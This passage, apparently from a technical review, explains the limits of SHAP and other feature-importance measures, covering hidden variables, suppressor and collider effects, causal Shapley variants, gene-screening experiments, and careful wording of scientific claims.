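Even a complete Rashomon set contains models that use only the recorded features. In *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2026) use a method called UNIVERSE to try to bound the importance a feature would have in the best model that also used the unrecorded ones.

Suppose patients in one region have a disease exactly when they have symptom a, and patients in another region have it exactly when they have symptom b. Half the patients live in each region, but the data don't record where. In both regions, each symptom occurs in half the patients, independently of the other. A rule that predicts the disease from a alone is always right in the first region and right half the time in the second, so its error is 25%. A rule based on b alone has the same error, and no rule that uses only a and b does better. Scrambling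 the values of a raises the error by 25 percentage points for the rule based on a but doesn't change it for the rule based on b, so an analyst who happened to fit the second rule would report zero importance for a. Across all the equally good rules, the importance of a ranges from 0 to 25 points. In the true model, which also uses the region, it is 25 points.

UNIVERSE generalises this idea. Each value of the unmeasured variables has its own best model of the recorded features, just as the two regions had separate rules. If the tolerance is wide enough to include all these models in the Rashomon set, the range of importance over the set covers the importance from each model. The method then widens the range to allow for sampling error and for differences in the data between the hidden groups.

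The analyst has to supply two numbers that can't be learned from the data: the largest error that any of the hidden groups' models has on the whole dataset, and how much a feature's importance can differ between groups. In tests on four datasets with simulated hidden groups, the intervals contained the true importance more often than the target of 80%. But Donnelly and colleagues set both numbers to their true values, so the results are better evidence for the mathematics than for how well the method would work with an analyst's guesses.

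The method is most useful for finding how strong an assumption must be to overturn a conclusion. Donnelly and colleagues applied it to loan repayment data, where an external credit-risk score was important in every near-optimal decision tree. The best tree was 71% accurate. Once the set included trees with 68% accuracy, the lower bound on the score's importance reached zero, even if the feature's importance didn't differ between hidden groups. They conclude that other, more interpretable features could easily replace the score, but the calculation shows only how little predictive power a replacement would need, not that any available feature has it.

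## Moving from rankings to scientific claims

If a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network all predict well, and the same feature keeps ranking near the top when each is retrained, that is good evidence that accurate models use the feature. Researchers usually want to claim further that the feature carries information about the outcome, or that it causes the outcome. Either claim can be false even if every accurate model gives the same ranking.

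### A high rank for an unrelated feature

Suppose a clinic weighs patients in their clothes and wants to predict their body weight, Y. Let N be the weight of the clothes. For simplicity, assume Y and N are independent standard normal variables, measured from their averages. The data contain the scale reading, X₁ = Y + N, and the weight of the clothes, X₂ = N. The best predictor is X₁ − X₂, which equals Y exactly.

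This model is linear, so the marginal SHAP values are X₁ and −X₂. Their mean absolute values are 1.13 and 0.80, which gives X₂ 41% of the total. Yet X₂, the weight of a patient's clothes, does not by itself help predict the patient's body weight. X₂ is a suppressor variable, a feature unrelated to the outcome that improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

Every model family that learns this function will give X₂ about the same share, so agreement between families doesn't reveal the problem. Most of the usual follow-up tests don't reveal it either.

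| Measure | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Share of marginal SHAP | 59% | 41% |
| Share of conditional SHAP | 69% | 31% |
| Permutation importance (squared error) | 4 | 2 |
| Ablation (squared error) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Variance explained by the feature alone | 50% | 0% |

Only the last row shows that X₂ is unrelated to body weight. Conditional SHAP reduces X₂'s share but makes its values harder to interpret, because each value is ¼X₁ − ½X₂ and so depends partly on the scale reading. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) found the same kind of mixing in a similar two-feature problem.

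Whether the credit for X₂ is a mistake depends on what "carries information" means. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) counts a feature as important only if it is statistically dependent on the outcome. Any credit for X₂ is then a false positive. Many popular explanation methods did poorly on the paper's simulated data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients among the methods that give credit to suppressor variables.

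But a clinic that stopped recording the weight of clothes could explain only half as much of the variance as it can now. A definition based on one feature at a time also misses features that matter only in combination. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an outcome that is 1 when exactly one of two coin tosses comes up heads. Neither toss alone helps to predict the outcome, but together they determine it. The claim that a feature carries information is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the feature does so alone or in addition to other features, and which ones.

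### Colliders, confounders and mediators

The scale reading has two causes, body weight and clothing weight. Statisticians call a variable with two causes a collider. The causes are independent in the whole population, but among people with the same reading, those with heavier clothes must have lighter bodies. Holding a collider fixed creates an association between its causes, known as collider bias.

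*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated diabetes test. Some patients eat breakfast before the test, against instructions, and the carbohydrates raise their blood glucose. In the simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes, which adds 40 to the glucose reading. Each gram of carbohydrate adds 0.4, and the reading also includes random noise. By the simulation's formula, a patient with a reading of 130 has a 99% chance of diabetes after eating 20 grams of carbohydrate, a 21% chance after 60 grams, and a chance below 0.1% after 100 grams.

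High carbohydrate intake therefore gets negative Shapley values. The model is right to lower its prediction after a big breakfast, because the meal can explain a high glucose reading in a patient without diabetes. The meal has no effect on whether the patient has diabetes, but a careless reader could take the negative values to mean that a big breakfast protects against it.

Confounding arises when a feature and the outcome share a cause. Smoking leads people to carry lighters and also causes lung cancer. If the data don't record smoking, every accurate model will rely on whether a person carries a lighter. Carrying a lighter does help predict cancer, but taking lighters away would not prevent any. Recording smoking solves the problem only if the records are accurate. If many smokers deny smoking, carrying a lighter will keep part of its importance.

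Mediation can hide a real cause. Suppose the dose of a drug affects stroke risk only through blood pressure. A model with both features needs only blood pressure to predict the risk, so marginal SHAP assigns the dose zero, even though the dose is the only one of the two that a doctor can change directly. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) analyzes a chain of this form. For a prediction 0.5 above the average, its conditional SHAP values are 0.25 each for the cause and the mediator, whereas marginal SHAP would assign all 0.5 to the mediator.

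All of these SHAP values describe the model correctly. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's documentation by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, recommends SHAP for explaining models and diagnosing problems, but warns against using it to decide which features to change in order to change an outcome. Scott Lundberg, who created SHAP, co-wrote the article.

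### Shapley values that use a causal graph

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argued in 2020 that fixing the mathematical problems of Shapley-based importance creates a need for causal reasoning. Several methods now do this reasoning with a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. An intervention on X, written do(X), removes the arrows into X, so the value of X no longer gives information about its usual causes.

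The methods differ in what they intervene on and in what they measure:

- Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues proposed in 2020, set the known features by intervention and measure the model's expected output, E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].
- do-Shapley, which Jung and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes the same interventions but measures the expected outcome, E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) identifies this as the key difference between the two.
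- cc-Shapley (causal context Shapley), from Martin and Haufe, observes the feature under study as usual and intervenes only on the others.

In cc-Shapley, the contribution of feature Xⱼ in the context of a set of features S is

$$I_{do(S)}(X_j)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_j,do(S)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(S)]$$

and the cc-Shapley value averages this over all sets S with the usual Shapley weights. For the weight of the clothes, the contribution is zero in every context. Setting the scale reading by hand would break its link to the body, so the clothes could no longer reveal anything about body weight. More generally, Martin and Haufe prove that a feature gets a value of zero if the graph implies that it is independent of the outcome.

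The chain from the *Computationally Feasible Framework* paper shows how much these methods differ. Suppose a drug dose A determines a hormone level B, and B determines a symptom C, with equal noise added at each step. The best model for predicting B from A and C is then (A + C)/2. For a patient with A = C = 1, the prediction is 1, and the average prediction is 0.5. The paper gives the causal Shapley values, and the other rows follow from the definitions.

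| Method | Dose (a cause) | Symptom (an effect) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Causal Shapley | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| cc-Shapley | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| do-Shapley | 0.50 | 0 |

Treating the symptom would not change the hormone level, and only do-Shapley gives the symptom a value of zero. Causal Shapley values credit the symptom because the model's output depends on it, and cc-Shapley credits it because it carries information about the hormone. Despite its name, cc-Shapley measures information about the outcome, with collider bias removed, rather than causal effects. It is therefore relevant to claims that a feature is informative, and do-Shapley to claims that a feature is a cause.

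The methods differ in the same way on the diabetes test. do-Shapley gives zero to both glucose and breakfast because neither causes diabetes, so it can't show which measurements help with a diagnosis. Causal Shapley values still make breakfast look protective. Martin and Haufe also adapted asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. The adapted version handles the breakfast example correctly, but when a mediator lies between a feature and the outcome, it credits the feature only if the feature is the cause of the outcome, not its effect.

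cc-Shapley values don't add up to the difference between the prediction and its average. In the table they sum to 0.69 instead of 0.5. Percentage shares based on them are therefore hard to interpret. They also use the best possible predictor of the outcome and not any particular fitted model, so they can't show how a forest differs from a network.

### How well cc-Shapley works, and its need for a graph

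Martin and Haufe first tested the idea on 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each. They measured how one feature's regression coefficient changed when they accounted for a second feature. When the second feature acted mainly as a collider, ordinary conditioning often moved the coefficient far from its value in a one-feature regression, while intervention left it almost unchanged. They inferred the causal graphs from the data using an algorithm called DirectLiNGAM, which is possible for linear systems whose noise is not normally distributed.

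The next simulation modeled diabetes using blood glucose, average blood sugar and body-mass index as features. A high body-mass index raises the risk of diabetes in the simulation, yet ordinary Shapley values gave it a negative association. Both sugar measurements are colliders, because body-mass index and diabetes each affect them. The cc-Shapley values restored the positive association.

The one real dataset contains the concentrations of eight proteins in cells, with a graph from earlier research. The task was to predict the level of the protein PKA. For another protein, PKC, ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, while cc-Shapley values were slightly positive, as in an analysis of PKC alone. This is weak evidence that cc-Shapley is right, since nobody knows the correct values and Martin and Haufe themselves argue that analysing one feature at a time is not enough.

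The results also depend on having the right graph. In a heated house, for example, X₂ could be how cold it is outside, X₁ how hard the heating runs, and Y the indoor temperature. A thermostat runs the heating harder on cold days, so X₁ = X₂ + U, where U is the residents' random adjustments, and Y = X₁ − X₂. If X₂ and U are independent standard normals, these data have the same distribution as the clinic's.

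In the house, however, X₂ has a real effect. With the heating held fixed, colder weather lowers the indoor temperature. The data show no overall association only because the thermostat compensates. The cc-Shapley value of X₂ is −X₂/2 under the house's graph and 0 under the clinic's, and no amount of data on these three variables could show which graph is right. This ambiguity is common even though exact cancellation is unusual, because several graphs always fit linear, normally distributed data equally well.

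Few people could draw a reliable causal graph for 24 clinical variables, and the graph must also include every common cause of those variables. Bucur (2025), who helped develop causal Shapley values, lists later work that infers the graph with DirectLiNGAM, which replaces expert knowledge with assumptions about linearity and noise. Computation is another obstacle because cc-Shapley fits two models for every feature in every context, and with 24 features, each feature has over eight million contexts.

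### Which measures detect which association

Without a causal graph, a researcher can still find out whether a feature is associated with the outcome. The guide by Ewald and colleagues explains which importance measures can show this. It separates three questions, each of which requires a different score. A doctor might ask whether a biomarker is associated with the disease at all, whether it adds information when all the other biomarkers are available, or whether it adds information to one particular group of them.

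The table gives the main results. "Best possible" means that no other model has a lower expected squared error or cross-entropy, a common loss for predicted probabilities.

| Measure | A non-zero value shows an association with the outcome | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a model with only this feature | Alone | Best possible model |
| Permutation importance | Alone | The feature is independent of the others among rows with the same outcome |
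| Conditional permutation importance | Given all other features | None |
| Ablation | Given all other features | Best possible models with and without the feature |
| Conditional SAGE | Given some set of other features, possibly none | Best possible model |

Conditional permutation importance shuffles a feature only among rows that are similar in the other features. It works for any model, so it would seem the safest choice if the shuffling preserved the relationships between features exactly, but in practice a researcher has to estimate those relationships.

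A value of zero is harder to interpret. A model that minimises squared error predicts only the average outcome, so it does not use a feature that changes how much the outcome varies but not its average. For most of these measures, zero rules out an association only if the model is the best possible one for cross-entropy. Permutation importance also requires the features to be independent.

The guide excludes SHAP because SHAP values don't use the outcomes, but the reasoning behind the last row of the table also applies to conditional SHAP. If the model predicts the true average outcome for every combination of features, a non-zero conditional SHAP value means that the feature is associated with the outcome given some set of the other features. The clothes are associated with body weight in this way because they help predict it once the scale reading is known.

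Marginal SHAP offers no such guarantee, because large opposing coefficients can cancel in the predictions, as they did in the earlier example of two near-copies. In one of the guide's counterexamples, x₁ and x₂ are identical and unrelated to the outcome. The model x₁ − x₂ always predicts zero, which is the best possible prediction, yet marginal SHAP would rank both features high.

Something similar happened in the guide's simulation. The outcome depended on X₄, X₅ and their product. X₃ was strongly correlated with X₄, while X₁ and X₂ were nearly identical to each other and unrelated to everything else. A linear model with interactions explained 99.7% of the variance in new data but included the term 0.36X₁ − 0.36X₂. Permutation importance therefore ranked X₁ and X₂ as important, and it missed X₃. Models with one feature each correctly identified X₃, X₄ and X₅ as related to the outcome.

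By the simulation's formula, X₄ adds a little information even when all the other features are known, because X₃ is not a perfect copy of it. The guide says that only X₅ does, and that ablation correctly showed this. Removing X₄ would raise the squared error by about 0.02, compared with about 2 for X₅. An increase that small is invisible on a bar chart beside the one for X₅, which is a good reason to report numbers and intervals.

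Comparing model families is useful because nobody can be sure of having the best possible model. Burk and colleagues suggest approximating it by searching over several kinds of model or combining them. A forest that predicts much worse than a network should count for less in a claim about the data, even if the forest itself is of interest. The guide points out that a direct statistical test is simpler than any of these measures for determining whether a feature is associated with the outcome at all.

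### Screening, hypotheses and faults in data

SHAP rankings can be useful in research without supporting a causal claim. For example, a biologist with 20,000 genes and the budget to test 20 can use a ranking to choose which ones to test. *From Prediction to Mechanism*, a review of research on plants and their microbes, describes SHAP as an increasingly common way to choose candidate genes, proteins and microbes for further study. A ranking is useful for this if the features at the top turn out to matter more often than the others, even if it is wrong about some of them.

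Experiments have supported some of the candidates that SHAP identified. *Benchmarking Feature Selection Methods and Prediction Models for Flowering Time Prediction* describes a study of drought tolerance in rice in which SHAP identified the gene OsRAV11. Later experiments suggested that the gene affects both flowering and the response to drought. However, a single success doesn't show how well the ranking works, because a gene chosen some other way might also have had an effect.

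*Prediction of plant complex traits via integration of multi-omics data* (2024) provides the missing comparison. Wang, Lehti-Shiu and colleagues predicted when thale cress, a small plant common in genetics research, would flower. Their data covered 383 natural strains and included DNA variants, gene activity and chemical marks on the DNA. They fitted random forests and linear models, then scored the genes by mean absolute SHAP and two other importance measures. They counted a gene as important if it scored in the top 5%.

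They then compared normal plants with mutants that lacked particular genes. Of 21 important genes not already known to control flowering, nine (42.9%) changed the flowering time when disabled, three of them only together with a closely related gene. They ran the same test on 37 genes that the models had not ranked as important, and 16 (43.2%) changed the flowering time. The paper's abstract reports the nine successes but not the results for the 37 other genes.

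In this experiment, highly ranked genes were no more likely than others to affect flowering. But with so few genes, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −27 to +26 percentage points, so a moderate benefit remains possible. Wang and colleagues also note that all the mutants came from one strain, while the models were trained on hundreds, and that 383 strains are very few for more than 20,000 features. The mutants came from an existing collection in their laboratory, and the importance scores did not come from SHAP alone. The result is therefore a reason for caution about this kind of screening, but it does not establish how well SHAP works.

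Other results in the same study are more favourable. For two of the three types of data, SHAP ranked more of the 426 genes known to affect flowering in the top 1% than chance would, though this did not hold for the top 5%. The SHAP results also matched a known mechanism. A working copy of the gene FRI makes a plant wait for a cold period before it flowers. Plants grown at 10 °C get that cold anyway, so FRI should matter less for them. FRI's activity had zero SHAP importance at 10 °C, but the gene ranked 14th at 16 °C.

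Finding faults in data may be the strongest use of SHAP, because it requires only the modest claim that the fitted model uses the feature. For example, a model meant to predict an infection will be useless for early warning if it relies mostly on an antibiotic that doctors prescribe after diagnosis, whatever the causal relationships are. Comparing model families also helps, since one family may exploit a flaw that another can't, as with the memorised genes in the cancer-vaccine study.

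A strange-looking SHAP value is not always a fault, though, because the feature could be correcting another measurement. Someone who saw that a big breakfast lowered the predicted risk of diabetes might remove breakfast from the model and make its diagnoses worse. This possibility is worth checking before deleting a feature.

### Wording and reporting for each claim

Sarpong and Commey found three kinds of unsupported claim in published papers. The first is that a feature caused a prediction. The second is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by its SHAP value, which mistakes a comparison with the average for the effect of a one-unit change. The third is that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon.

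The table gives suggested wording for each of the four claims, using the keratoconus study's question about eye rubbing as an example. The wording is illustrative and does not report that study's results.

| Claim | Suitable wording | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| This fitted model uses the feature | "Eye rubbing had the largest mean absolute SHAP value in our random forest." | Model and output units, value function, background data, rows explained, explainer and version, sampling error |
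| Accurate models in general use the feature | "Eye rubbing ranked in the top three in at least 90% of the retrained models in each family." | Families tried, accuracy required, number of retrained models, range of importance in each family |
| The feature carries information about the outcome | "Eye rubbing improved predictions for new patients when the other 23 variables were already available." | Whether the association is alone or given other features, loss on held-out data, confidence interval, number of features tested |
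| The feature causes the outcome | "Under the causal graph shown, rubbing less would lower the risk of keratoconus." | The graph and the reasons for it, likely unmeasured common causes, an estimate of the effect, any experiment |

Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for the claim about a fitted model. Besides the settings in the table, it includes the definition and grouping of features, the random seeds, a check that the explanation responds to the model and data, and the known failure modes. They designed it for explanations of single predictions, so it doesn't cover the evidence the other claims need.

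It is also important to name the model that the SHAP values describe. *Machine Learning Triage of LDLR Variants of Uncertain Significance Using Predictor Concordance* (2026) used XGBoost to classify genetic variants but, because of a software incompatibility, computed SHAP values for a random forest trained on the same data. KernelSHAP would have worked on the XGBoost model, but the paper states clearly that the values describe the forest and not the XGBoost model, so readers know what the ranking refers to.

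Verbs and adjectives need as much care as numbers because some of them imply a cause, such as "drives", "determines", "protective" and "risk-reducing". "Predicts" and "is associated with" suit a claim about information. In the breakfast example, it is accurate to say that "higher carbohydrate intake lowered the predicted probability of diabetes at a given glucose reading", but not that "carbohydrate intake was protective".

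A paper that reports a follow-up experiment on highly ranked features should also report how many low-ranked features passed the same test, as Wang and colleagues did.
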